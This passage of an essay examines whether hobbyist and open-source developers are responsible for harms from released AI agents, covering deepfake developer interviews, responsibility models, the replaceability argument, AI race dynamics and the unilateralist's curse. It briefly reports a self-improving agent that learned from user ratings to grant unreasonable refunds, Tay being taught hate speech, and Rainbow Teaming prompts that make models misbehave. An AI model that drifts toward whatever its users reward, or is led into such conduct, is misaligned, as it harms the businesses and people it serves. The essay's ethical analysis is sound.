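The Free Software Foundation may well be right about licences, but its argument concerns the terms on which to publish a program. A developer can accept all of it and still decide to keep a dangerous agent private. Grodzinsky and colleagues reply that a strong ethical link remains between the original developers and later ones, whatever the GPL does to their legal ties. They even hold that open-source developers' lack of control over users increases their responsibility. Responsibility normally depends on control, but developers have complete control until they publish and know that they will then lose it, which makes this claim more plausible.

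Several interviewees also said that the software was just a tool. One argued that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture, or Photoshop for a faked photograph. Wolf and colleagues, who also use the paint example, agree about ordinary paint. But they would hold a maker partly responsible if its spray paint turned out to be particularly useful for large-scale graffiti and it did nothing to discourage that use. Floridi (2013), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, argues more generally that things which are morally neutral in themselves can still do a lot to help or hinder wrongdoing. The comparison with paint is weaker still for agents, because a fraudster can have an agent find victims, write to each of them and answer their replies, which would once have needed a willing accomplice.

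One interviewee partly conceded the point about design. He thought a built-in restriction would stop many people who wanted to make such pornography, because they usually cared little about how the software worked, but that it would not stop good programmers. The leaders had discussed a filter for pornographic images and a watermark, but other people could have removed either, and the leaders feared that users would move to a "fork", a separately developed copy, with no ethical rules. Nobody had tested which view was right. The fear of forks is less convincing for agents, at least for some safeguards. For example, a spending limit protects the user's own money, so most users have no reason to look for a version without one.

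The remaining defences are hard to reconcile. Some interviewees said that familiarity with deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video. Others said there was little danger because convincing fakes were hard to make, even though the project's leaders were working to make them more realistic. Many also thought the technology would spread whatever they did, which is a separate argument about whether one developer's restraint achieves anything.

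### Flawed code and harmful use

Widder and colleagues place harms on a continuum from implementation harms, which developers can fix without changing what the software is for, to use harms, which would remain even if the code were perfect. An agent that leaks a password through a programming error does implementation harm, while the harm from a stalker tracking someone with a flawless agent comes from the use itself.

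Publishing the code helps with implementation harms because other people can find the flaw. One interviewee recalled a closed-source deepfake app in which someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner, something open code tends to expose. But openness makes use harms worse, because a malicious user gets working software without having to build it, and nobody can see what they do with it. A developer who says that anyone can check the code has therefore addressed only the implementation harms.

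Self-improving agents make the line harder to draw. If a released copy learns from its user's ratings to give unreasonable refunds, as an agent did in one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, the developer didn't write that behaviour and the user may not have wanted it. It is probably closer to an implementation flaw, since a better update rule might have prevented it. But people reading the published code would not find an instruction to give refunds.

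The project's leaders did try to discourage harmful use. They published a statement against non-consensual and deceptive deepfakes, banned people who asked for help with pornography, and refused technical support for it. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one said. They also adopted a code of conduct and removed pornographic images from old discussion threads on GitHub. Some of this was a response to pressure, as Google had delisted the project and GitHub had put its page behind a login. The leaders complained, with some justification, that a rival project that linked directly to a pornographic site had apparently not had the same trouble.

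Refusing to help people make pornography was easy for the leaders and probably did some good, because beginners need help. But the leaders acknowledged that people could still get support by not mentioning pornography. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, tried not to read those parts, and used the reports to improve the software. He could no longer claim ignorance of these uses, and his improvements helped those users along with everyone else.

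The study by Widder and colleagues shows which defences thoughtful developers use and how those defences hold up when the developers have to explain them. But eleven people from one project cannot show what open-source developers in general believe. The interviewees belonged to a community already proud of its ethics, volunteered through a message a leader posted, and described their own conduct. Widder and colleagues warn about both self-reports and generalising, and call the project an extreme case.

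Paid engineers disclaim responsibility too. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* reports interviews with 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and academia. Many did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to address, or as within their power, because their modules passed through so many hands before becoming a product.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest evidence, from a workshop on responsible openness. Of the 75 people who registered, 41 came from academia and only 11 from industry. Participants readily agreed that people should treat AI as a shared resource for the public good, but disagreed about how to achieve this. Some proposals would have compelled companies to open their models, while others set limits where full openness could cause harm. Several groups wanted safeguards against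 misuse, and some proposals included ways to withdraw a model. Many of these proposals treat Freedom 0 as open to question. But the workshop invited people with an interest in responsibility and did not ask hobbyists to account for their own releases, so it cannot show that the deepfake developers' successors think differently from them.

### What the software can and cannot do

This leaves open how much responsibility the author of a particular program bears. Wolf and colleagues propose looking first at features of the software rather than at what somebody later did with it. They adapt an idea from *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016).

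Floridi considers harms that arise from many actions, none of them wrong in itself. He compares the people and programs involved to a neural network. Past decisions are the inputs, the participants act on one another, and the output is a harm. Training a neural network sends the error backwards and adjusts every connection that contributed to it, and Floridi assigns responsibility in the same way. He holds everyone who helped cause the harm fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they were not involved. This borrows from strict liability in law, which does not require proof of fault. The group then changes its behaviour and repeats the process until the result is acceptable.

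Floridi admits that the proposal is sometimes unfair to people who meant no harm, and that it may make people too cautious to innovate. He adds that everyone should know the rule in advance, so that it mainly prevents harm rather than punishing people. This works better for a trade with inspectors and training courses than for hobbyists, who may never have heard of the rule.

Wolf and colleagues point out that Floridi's procedure stops at the inputs, so if an earlier author's program is an input to the harmful system, the procedure assigns that author no responsibility. They call this the Fixed History model and think it suits something like a compiler, which translates other people's code. For riskier software they propose the Chained History model, which joins the network that produces the program to the network that uses it and lets responsibility pass from the second back to the first.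 Five features help to choose between the models. The comparison below applies them to a script that stores notes on its user's computer and an agent that runs unattended with access to email and payments.

| Feature | Note-taking script | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware (closer means less responsibility) | Far from it | Far from it |
| Risk (more risk means more responsibility) | Low: a bug may lose some notes | High: it can send, spend and delete while nobody is watching |
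| Sensitivity of data (more means more) | Possibly private, but the notes stay on one computer | High: letters, passwords, card details |
| Control over users, or knowledge of them (more means less) | None once the script is public | None once the agent is public |
| Purpose (general means less, special means more) | Fairly general: it treats any text alike | Very general |

The two programs differ in risk and data. The script's author bears little responsibility if somebody uses it to plan a burglary, while the agent's author shares responsibility for much of what the agent does when other people use it. The author's share grows if the agent rewrites its own code because, according to Wolf and colleagues, learning after release is particularly risky and developers should foresee this. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that malicious users taught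 to post hate speech.

Generality should not reduce the responsibility of an agent's developer, as it does in the last row of the table. A touch-screen driver is general because it does one simple job for every application, whereas an agent is general because it can do almost anything, including most kinds of harm. Grodzinsky and colleagues apply the features to AI and also find that generality points towards less responsibility, but that the other relevant features point towards more. Wolf and colleagues can accept this criticism, because they say that their features are not a checklist and that none automatically takes priority. A developer therefore cannot work out how responsible they are by counting the rows on each side.

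No row concerns the developer's pay, qualifications or motives. Wolf and colleagues don't rule out considering intentions, but on their account a hobbyist who releases the unattended agent starts with the same obligations as a company that does.

Other people's responsibility can reduce the hobbyist's share. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a bug in an open-source library had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Grodzinsky and colleagues read his post as placing the responsibility on the library's developers. But OpenAI had chosen to use the library in a product for its own customers, and was far better able than the developers to test it there. Wolf and colleagues think an author's responsibility usually decreases as the chain of later products gets longer.

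### Repair and warning

A developer who discovers after release that an agent leaks passwords has a further duty, even if the release was reasonable at the time. Anyone who has created a continuing danger ought to reduce it if they can do so with modest effort or expense. The duty to compensate, one of the replies to the paralysis objection, also supports this conclusion. If the release was permissible only on condition that the developer made good the harm, a developer who does nothing about the harm breaks that condition.

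Floridi describes two Dutch court cases in which responsibility depended on how easily each party could correct the violation. Traffic rules allowed no more than two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined two others, the Supreme Court held in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily put things right. On one river, no more than three boats could moor abreast. When a fourth tied up alongside, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

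A developer who knows about a flaw usually owes users a warning. Writing "stop using this version, it exposes your passwords" at the top of the project's page takes a few minutes, and the developer may be the only person who knows. Repairing the flaw can be much harder, especially if the agent's copies have modified themselves so that one correction no longer fits them all. Developers can foresee this difficulty, which gives them a reason to build in a way to notify users, or to hold the agent back.

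A duty to repair released code could turn a gift into a lifetime of unpaid work. This is a serious objection, and here lack of pay does reduce the duty. A volunteer may stop maintaining a project if she says so clearly and does not leave people relying on protection that has ended. She also cannot compensate thousands of strangers out of her savings. But she still owes them the warning, however little she earned and however good her reasons for publishing were.

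### One developer's rules

Andy Matuschak designs experimental software for reading and learning, with research funding from many small donors. GPT-4 shocked him in 2023. He soon had many ideas for programs built on such models, but he also worried that the models would cause enormous harm. In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (Matuschak, 2023), he works out whether he may build a reading interface on a technology whose pace of development he thinks is reckless.

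A friend told Matuschak that he was not that important, and that any acceleration he caused would be imperceptible. Matuschak thinks this is basically right about his direct effect. But young designers copy him, start-ups turn his prototypes into products without adopting his ethics, and attractive demonstrations draw investment. He therefore also asks what would happen if everyone followed the rule "beneficial AI software in a low-risk field is fine". He expects it would displace jobs at an unprecedented rate. He acknowledges that his attempts at a better rule depend on terms nobody can measure, such as whether the economy can "accommodate" the people displaced.

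He ends by committing not to publish or deploy an AI-based system unless he thinks it likely to be of significant social benefit. He will not work on anything that could cause disastrous accidents, serve directly as a weapon or displace many jobs. He accepts that this rules out self-driving cars for now, despite the number of people who die on the roads. A critic could fairly object that those people are strangers too. Before deploying a system, he will give the public some way to take part in the decision, and he will keep it open so that he can withdraw the system if people decide against it. He acknowledges that this method suits experiments, and that a single trial of a sufficiently powerful system could do tremendous damage.

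The essay records one careful developer's intentions, and he says the rules are for himself, though several would suit other developers who work alone. He is not very worried about a program made for three friends, which is sensible as long as the program doesn't start writing to other people. He also examines his own motives and finds that he craves approval and fears falling behind. By the end he feels calmer about the reading interface and thinks it acceptable for now, though he still notices a "nagging hint of motivated reasoning".

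## Is building justified if someone less careful would build it anyway?

Many of the deepfake developers claimed only that their technology would spread anyway. The developer of a risky AI agent can go further and claim that building it makes the world safer, because somebody less careful would otherwise build it. This is the replaceability argument, and it has four premises:

1. Somebody will build the system whether or not I do.
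2. That person would be less careful than I am.
3. If I build it, I prevent the careless version or make its effects less bad.
4. Nothing else makes it wrong for me to build it.

The conclusion holds only if all four premises are true. Even if a developer is right that someone else will build a powerful system, building another one can still do harm.

### Clune's reasons

Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, has published the best current defence of building self-improving AI. He begins with the benefits of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks it could cure all diseases, give everyone a nearly free personal education and meet human needs without destroying more ecosystems. He writes of parents losing children to leukaemia and of people watching their parents decline with Alzheimer's. He expects massive disruption and says society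 will have to rethink how it shares out resources, but believes the good will probably outweigh the harm.

He also believes it is "inevitable" that humanity will make self-improving AI. He therefore wants people who care about safety to work on it, and thinks the best thing he can do is make it as safe and beneficial as possible. His last reason is that the methods behind self-improvement can also uncover dangers. He and his colleagues have worked on programs that automatically search leading AI models for surprising abilities and failures, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. One of these, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

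Clune mentions at the start that he has a company to promote. He also writes that he has lost many nights' sleep over the question and that he respects people who refuse to do this work. His case does not rest only on the claim that others would build the technology anyway, because he also thinks it is worth having. A developer who adopts only his claim that the technology is inevitable has a much weaker case.

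But if the technology is inevitable, any one builder can take less credit for its benefits. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she turns the job down, the charity hires somebody slightly less good who saves nine, so her taking it saves only one more life a week. Similarly, if other people will build self-improving AI anyway, most of the cures will arrive without Clune. He can count only the cures that come sooner because of him and the disasters that his care prevents. These could still be worth a great deal, but they are a small part of what he lists.

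Jeff Clune probably makes more difference than most people would in his place. He is a computer science professor who used to manage research at OpenAI and also works on AI safety, according to the Vector Institute's page *Jeff Clune*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advises in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable in it. By contrast, a hobbyist whose agent resembles dozens of others would change little by withholding or releasing it, and so has no great benefit to weigh against the risk.

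### How soon is "inevitable"?

A system that is certain to be built eventually may still be thirty years away. If a developer's restraint would only delay it, the case for building depends on how much that delay is worth.

Suppose a developer could delay by one month a system powerful enough either to end all disease or to kill everyone. About five million people die each month, so the delay would lead to at most about five million deaths that the system could have prevented. If researchers used that month to cut the chance of killing all eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save eight million lives on average, which would justify the delay, but half that reduction would save too few. The case for delay therefore depends largely on whether anybody uses the time. The stakes are far lower with ordinary agents, but a month may be enough for an email provider to learn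 to block a new kind of automated fraud, and the developer loses very little by waiting.

One developer usually can't delay a capability much by withholding it. Other people reproduced GPT-2 within months of OpenAI's decision to hold it back, and since the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine is already public, keeping a similar agent private delays almost nothing. Withholding an original method could cause a longer delay, and there is less reason to think that someone else was about to publish it.

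Some kind of self-improving AI may well be inevitable, but that does not make it inevitable that the first powerful one will run unsupervised. Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, call self-improvement "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* and think it may take time to achieve fully. They propose building AI that gets better at doing research together with people, from the first idea to the experiment, which they argue is safer and more achievable. Their proposal does not prove that the field will go that way, but it does show that experts disagree about which kind of system will come first. A developer who thinks the technology is coming can still choose to build a version in which a person approves each change.

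### Displacing a careless builder or joining one

The argument that someone else would do it anyway is most convincing about jobs, because whoever fills a vacancy keeps somebody else out. Publishing software doesn't keep other developers out, so a careless developer can still release an agent in April after a careful one releases theirs in March.

A careful release might displace a careless one because users prefer it, or because the other developer loses interest once someone else has built the system. People might also build on the careful version and keep the safeguards that don't get in their way.

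If the developer publishes the code, the careless builder can download the agent, delete the step that asks for permission and publish the result in an afternoon. People who could never have written an agent themselves can do the same. A hosted service gives less away, because its users never receive the code.

A careless builder who is displaced will go on to do something else. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticises the habit of comparing a worker with a single replacement. The replacement would otherwise have had another job, which somebody else now fills, and so on. Similarly, a developer who finds that his idea is taken may give up programming agents, or he may build something more dangerous to stand out.

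A calculation can show how these effects combine. It considers harm alone and leaves out the benefits, and its numbers are only illustrative. Let q be the chance of a careless release if the developer stays out, and H the harm that such a release would do. Building the system forestalls a share d of these careless releases. However, the developer's own system does an expected harm h, and the work makes a careless release more likely by e, because it gives other people code and ideas. Without the developer, the expected harm is qH. With the developer, it is

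$$\big(q(1-d)+e\big)H+h$$

Building therefore lowers the expected harm only if

$$qdH > h+eH$$

Suppose that q is 0.8, H is 100, h is 5 and e is 0.05. Building then adds 10 units of harm. If it prevents a tenth of careless releases, it avoids 8 units, so the developer should not build. If it prevents a fifth, it avoids 16, so building reduces harm overall. To break even, the developer has to prevent one in eight careless releases. If open release raises e to 0.15, building adds 20 units and the break-even share rises to a quarter. If the code stays private and e is zero, the share falls to one in sixteen.

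Nobody can measure d, the amount by which building lowers the chance of a careless release, for a system that does not exist yet. But a developer can at least say who would hold back if he built, and why. If he can't name such a person or group, d is probably close to zero. If the careless release is literally inevitable, d is exactly zero and building only adds harm, so the argument fails. The argument works only if a careless release is likely when the developer stays out and noticeably less likely when he builds.

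Clune partly avoids this difficulty because he hopes to make the technology safer, not to stop other people from building it. In the example, a safety tool that reduced the harm of a careless release from 100 to 90 would prevent 8 units of expected harm, even if it didn't stop anyone else from building. But a developer can often publish such a tool without publishing an agent. Clune could fairly reply that researchers have to test safety methods on systems that really do improve themselves, though they can do that without releasing those systems to the public.

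Even a very small e can matter. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls it a mistake to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high or when people take the chance very many times. He imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million. If each of many components in many reactors has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there will soon be a catastrophe. Similarly, a developer who adds a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible may be one of thousands who do so.

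The remaining empirical premise is that the other builder would be less careful. This isn't obviously true if the developer works alone, without a security team or anyone to review the design. If the other builder is a company that has both, the lone developer may be the less careful of the two, and the company could use the same argument to justify its own project.

For most independent developers who plan to publish their code, the argument probably fails even without a moral objection. It is more likely to hold if the developer knows of a specific careless project that is close to release, has some reason to think that project would stop, and can offer their own system without giving away the code.

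### Chemical weapons and arms sales

Philosophers discussed this defence long before anyone applied it to AI agents. Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover, 2003) starts with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid in the same way. Glover points out that if the defence is good, it is hard to think of a wicked job it would not excuse, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

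Glover nevertheless finds the argument hard to refute, because he thinks consequences should decide what we do. He rejects the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?" The scientist is proposing only that a biologist should take a weapons job when somebody equally qualified would take it if he refused, not that all biologists should work on weapons. If everyone followed that rule, the outcome would be the same as if the scientist alone did.

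Glover thinks the argument often fails because it neglects alternatives and side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do useful research instead. If he refuses openly on principle, he may slightly change what his colleagues consider respectable, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to keep up a pretence for years, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also describes "spirals", in which each person's choice affects the next person's. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and more people stop.

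These points are stronger for a hobbyist than for the scientist. The scientist may need the salary, whereas nobody is paying the hobbyist, who could spend the same evenings on a harmless program or a safety tool. Spirals are also likely among developers who watch one another's projects, because each agent that somebody publishes without testing makes it seem more normal to publish the next one that way. But Glover concedes that side effects will not always be enough to defeat the argument. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might have no reason to refuse the job. In such cases Glover accepts the argument, and adds that it may be better not to publicise this.

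Bernard Williams thought this kind of reasoning leaves out something important. *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his 1973 critique, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to work, and the strain of this is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who is likely to push the research more zealously.

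A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm they lead to, will tell George to take the job and think the answer obvious. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than what other people do. He connects that idea with integrity. Opposing chemical warfare is one of the commitments George has built his life around, but the utilitarian treats it as one more feeling to weigh.

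Williams also doubts that utilitarians can defend their view by appealing to side effects. He thinks people usually invoke them with little evidence to reach the respectable answer. George's choice is not public enough to set an example, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. This is a fair criticism of Glover when the person choosing is as obscure as George. It applies less to a developer who publishes code under his own name, since thousands of people may copy what he does.

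Glover replies that George would be putting his own integrity ahead of the people who could be killed if his refusal led to deadlier weapons. He compares Williams's view to a principle he takes from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not with my help. Glover admires people who live by this principle, but he warns against confusing admiration for their character with agreement about what they ought to do.

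That reply works because Williams stipulates that the other chemist is more zealous, whereas a real developer has to guess whether someone else would be less careful. Refusing to build something dangerous is not self-indulgent when the only reason to build it is such a guess. When the expected outcomes of building and refusing are close, as they often will be with such uncertain estimates, it seems reasonable for developers to decide based on their own responsibility.

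Arms sales fit the replaceability argument better than released code does. If a government wants a certain number of rifles and one country refuses to supply them, another can fill the order, though the buyer may have to wait longer, pay more or accept worse weapons. Other sellers may also change their behaviour. In 1977 the United Nations Security Council made an arms embargo on South Africa compulsory, though South Africa went on making its own weapons. Such agreement is much harder to reach among thousands of independent developers. An exporter also chooses the customer and supplies a limited quantity, whereas a developer who publishes an agent makes it free to everyone at once.

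### When several people do the same harm

Suppose two developers publish equally dangerous agents on the same day, and either agent alone would have given fraudsters everything they needed. Each developer can truthfully say that his own release made no difference.

Parfit discusses a simpler case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither killer makes the outcome worse, given what the other does. Parfit calls it absurd to conclude, from the effects of each act alone, that neither acted wrongly. He holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. To keep the set from including everybody in the world, he limits it to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The two developers form such a group. The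 scientists behind the major biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century formed a larger one, since those programmes could not have existed without biologists and doctors willing to work on them.

Sometimes each person makes a difference too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes the general puzzle, in which enough people acting in some way produce a bad result although no single person's act seems to matter. If a thousand published agents each make online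 fraud very slightly easier, each developer has contributed to the problem.

Parfit's principle covers cases where both people have acted, but the replaceability argument is often about somebody who only would have acted. If the careless developer doesn't build because the careful one does, only one person has released anything. Another of Parfit's examples helps the careful developer here. One man has tricked a victim into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second man can save somebody else's life by an act that also kills the victim at once, without pain. Parfit thinks the second man should do it, because the victim is no worse off and another person lives. He holds the poisoner responsible for the death.

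So a developer who really leaves nobody worse off, and helps some people, may have acted rightly. But in that example the victim has already drunk the poison, whereas a developer who reasons this way is usually responding to harm he only predicts.

Replaceability can also be a reason not to build. In another of Parfit's examples, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and five are willing to help. If you are one of the five and could save ten other people on your own elsewhere, you should leave the miners to the other four. A careful developer who believes that equally careful people are already working on a system should therefore do something else, such as testing their work.

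Another objection is that a developer who publishes a dangerous kind of agent when most others hold it back is unfairly taking advantage of their restraint. Glover thinks it is unfair to leave a task to other people only if that makes it harder for them, as when someone stops helping to push a car uphill. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on his essay, argues in reply that people who care about fairness object to shirking even when it adds to no one's burden. The developers who held back can object on either view, because they gave up attention and credit to keep the agent unpublished, and the publisher made that sacrifice useless.

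### Taking a bad job for good reasons

MacAskill makes the most careful case for doing harmful work on the ground that somebody else would do it anyway. He argues that it is often ethically better to take a well-paid but "morally controversial" job, such as one in the petrochemical or arms industry, and give much of the salary to charity than to take an innocent job that pays less. In his example, if Sophie refuses a job as a petrochemical engineer, another engineer will take it and produce at least as much carbon dioxide as she would have. If she accepts, nobody is worse off and the people her donations help are better off. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of hit men and child traffickers.

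MacAskill's best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill challenges anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation to explain why people admire Schindler. The example shows that taking part in something bad can be right. But Schindler could see whom he was saving and controlled what his factories made, whereas a developer who has published an agent can't control the copies or the people who use them.

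MacAskill's conditions are stricter than the calculation above. Often a worker mainly changes who suffers the harm rather than reducing it. A financial trader who speculates on wheat, for example, will hurt different people than her replacement would have. If she does less harm than the replacement, MacAskill compares her to somebody who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, she is creating a new threat, and the benefit has to be much greater than the harm. He notes that most people think it would be wrong to cause the deaths of 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others.

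A released agent will also harm different people than the careless version would have. If the developer's agent displaces a more dangerous one, the diverted train is a fair comparison. But if it is just one more agent on the market, the developer has created a new threat, and on MacAskill's view it isn't enough for the benefits to slightly outweigh the harms.

According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their earnings, while the harm weighs on them less because they share responsibility for it with a whole industry. The post quotes a man named Allen, who says he worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. He thinks the people who packaged mortgages into securities could not undo the damage even by giving away all the money they ever made. That is one man's estimate, but developers can deceive themselves in the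 same way if they take full credit for their safeguards and see misuse as everybody's responsibility.

MacAskill's allies have since become more cautious about replaceability. 80,000 Hours, which had helped to popularise the idea, wrote in 2015 that confident claims of low impact need much more detailed analysis than people usually give them. It advised readers to ask anyone who makes such a claim to elaborate. A developer who says "someone else would have done it" should also be able to elaborate.

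### How a race changes everyone's care

The argument so far treats the other builder's carelessness as fixed, but racing can make people careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

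Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus r, where r measures the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins if r is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if r is 1. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When none of the n teams knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses the safety level

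$$s=\frac{\mu}{rn}$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The formula balances two effects. A team that cuts its safety a little becomes more likely to win, and the gain is larger when enmity is high and skill matters less. But it also runs an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, and with n equal teams those are only one in n. The more teams there are, the less each one loses by being reckless.

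The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

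Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. In the two-team case in the table, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take full precautions, but a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In the model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about capabilities than to know something, although when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

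The model poses a problem for anyone who joins a race in order to be its careful member. All the teams in it want the same things, and none is careless by nature. They cut corners because they are competing. A new entrant is under the same pressure, and its arrival usually leads the others to take less care too. In the model, Clune's company is one more team, however sincere its founders are. He could answer that the model leaves out real differences in how careful people are.

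The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, so it suits a race to superintelligence much better than the market for personal assistants, where many agents can coexist. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong thread on the paper, a commenter objected that teams may have to make their systems safe in some respects just to get them to work. The objection applies to an assistant that keeps deleting its user's files, but less to one that only harms strangers. Someone in the thread also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

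Armstrong and colleagues think the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. An independent developer who fears a careless rival can similarly take the idea to an existing, careful project. The developer would give up sole control, and probably some of the credit.

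## Why can a developer's own judgement about release go wrong?

A developer may ignore her rivals and ask only whether releasing her agent would do more good than harm. Even if she is honest, careful and no more optimistic than anyone else, her answer may be a poor guide, because other people with similar designs are asking the same question, and an agent like hers will be released if even one of them answers yes.

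When many people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides for all of them, so harmful actions happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) mention a case from biology in *It Only Takes One*. One team synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published the genome, although other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

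### How the curse works

Suppose that N developers could each release the same design. V is the true value of the release to everyone, and it is negative if the release does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each developer's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of everybody else's, and she releases the design if her estimate is positive. F(x) is the chance that an error is at most x. If V is negative, a developer correctly holds back when her error is at most −V, which has a chance of F(−V). The chance that all N hold back is that number multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one of them releases the design is

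$$P = 1-F(-V)^N$$

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero in which about two-thirds of errors are smaller than one unit. If V is −1, a single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly releasing the design. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 50% with four developers, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. The harm from the design and the accuracy of each developer's judgement are the same in every case.

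All the developers in this model want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. But whether the design gets out depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of twenty is typically almost two units too high, even though the average would probably be close to the truth. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item is worth.

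If a release would be beneficial, one developer's excessive caution does little damage, because somebody else will probably go ahead. But if a release would be harmful, a single developer who is too optimistic can cause the harm even when all the others hold back. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, for example, but it took only one. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking that a few "could do little harm".

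The curse is milder when people can undo the action, although undoing it still wastes effort. Nobody can take back open weights, so checks before their release matter more, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasises.

The unilateralist's curse is also a problem for the replaceability argument. A developer who claims that somebody else would release the same system is claiming that she is not the only one who could. If she is right, her release makes the most difference when everybody else holds back, and they may be holding back because they have examined the design and decided against releasing it.

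### Three ways to reduce the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The developers can share their evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. But a developer who doesn't know who else has her design can't invite them to a meeting, and a public appeal for them to come forward could give the idea away. That would be an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information. She can instead show the design privately to a few competent people who stand in for the unknown others. They can help without being wiser than she is, as long as they make different mistakes. They may still disagree after a full discussion, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge.

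She can also discount her own estimate. A sensible bidder offers less than she thinks an item is worth, because if she wins, everybody else probably thought it was worth less. Similarly, the developer should ask what the release is worth assuming hers is the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before anyone acts on it, in an example where actions are as likely to be good as bad and their true values vary as much as the errors in people's estimates. If only one person can act, she should act on any positive estimate. If two people can act, the threshold is 0.54, and if four can, it is 1.

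This method doesn't require an exact count of the other developers. The first of them raises the threshold by 0.54 and the next two together raise it by slightly less, so recognising that somebody else probably has the design matters more than knowing how many do. If she is the only person who could release it, there is no curse, but that is rarely a safe assumption about an agent assembled from public models and public code. A greater difficulty is that nobody can measure an agent's value in these units, and Bostrom and colleagues think the full calculation is usually infeasible. As a rougher version, the developer can imagine that several others have built the same agent and all decided to keep it private, and ask what they might have noticed.

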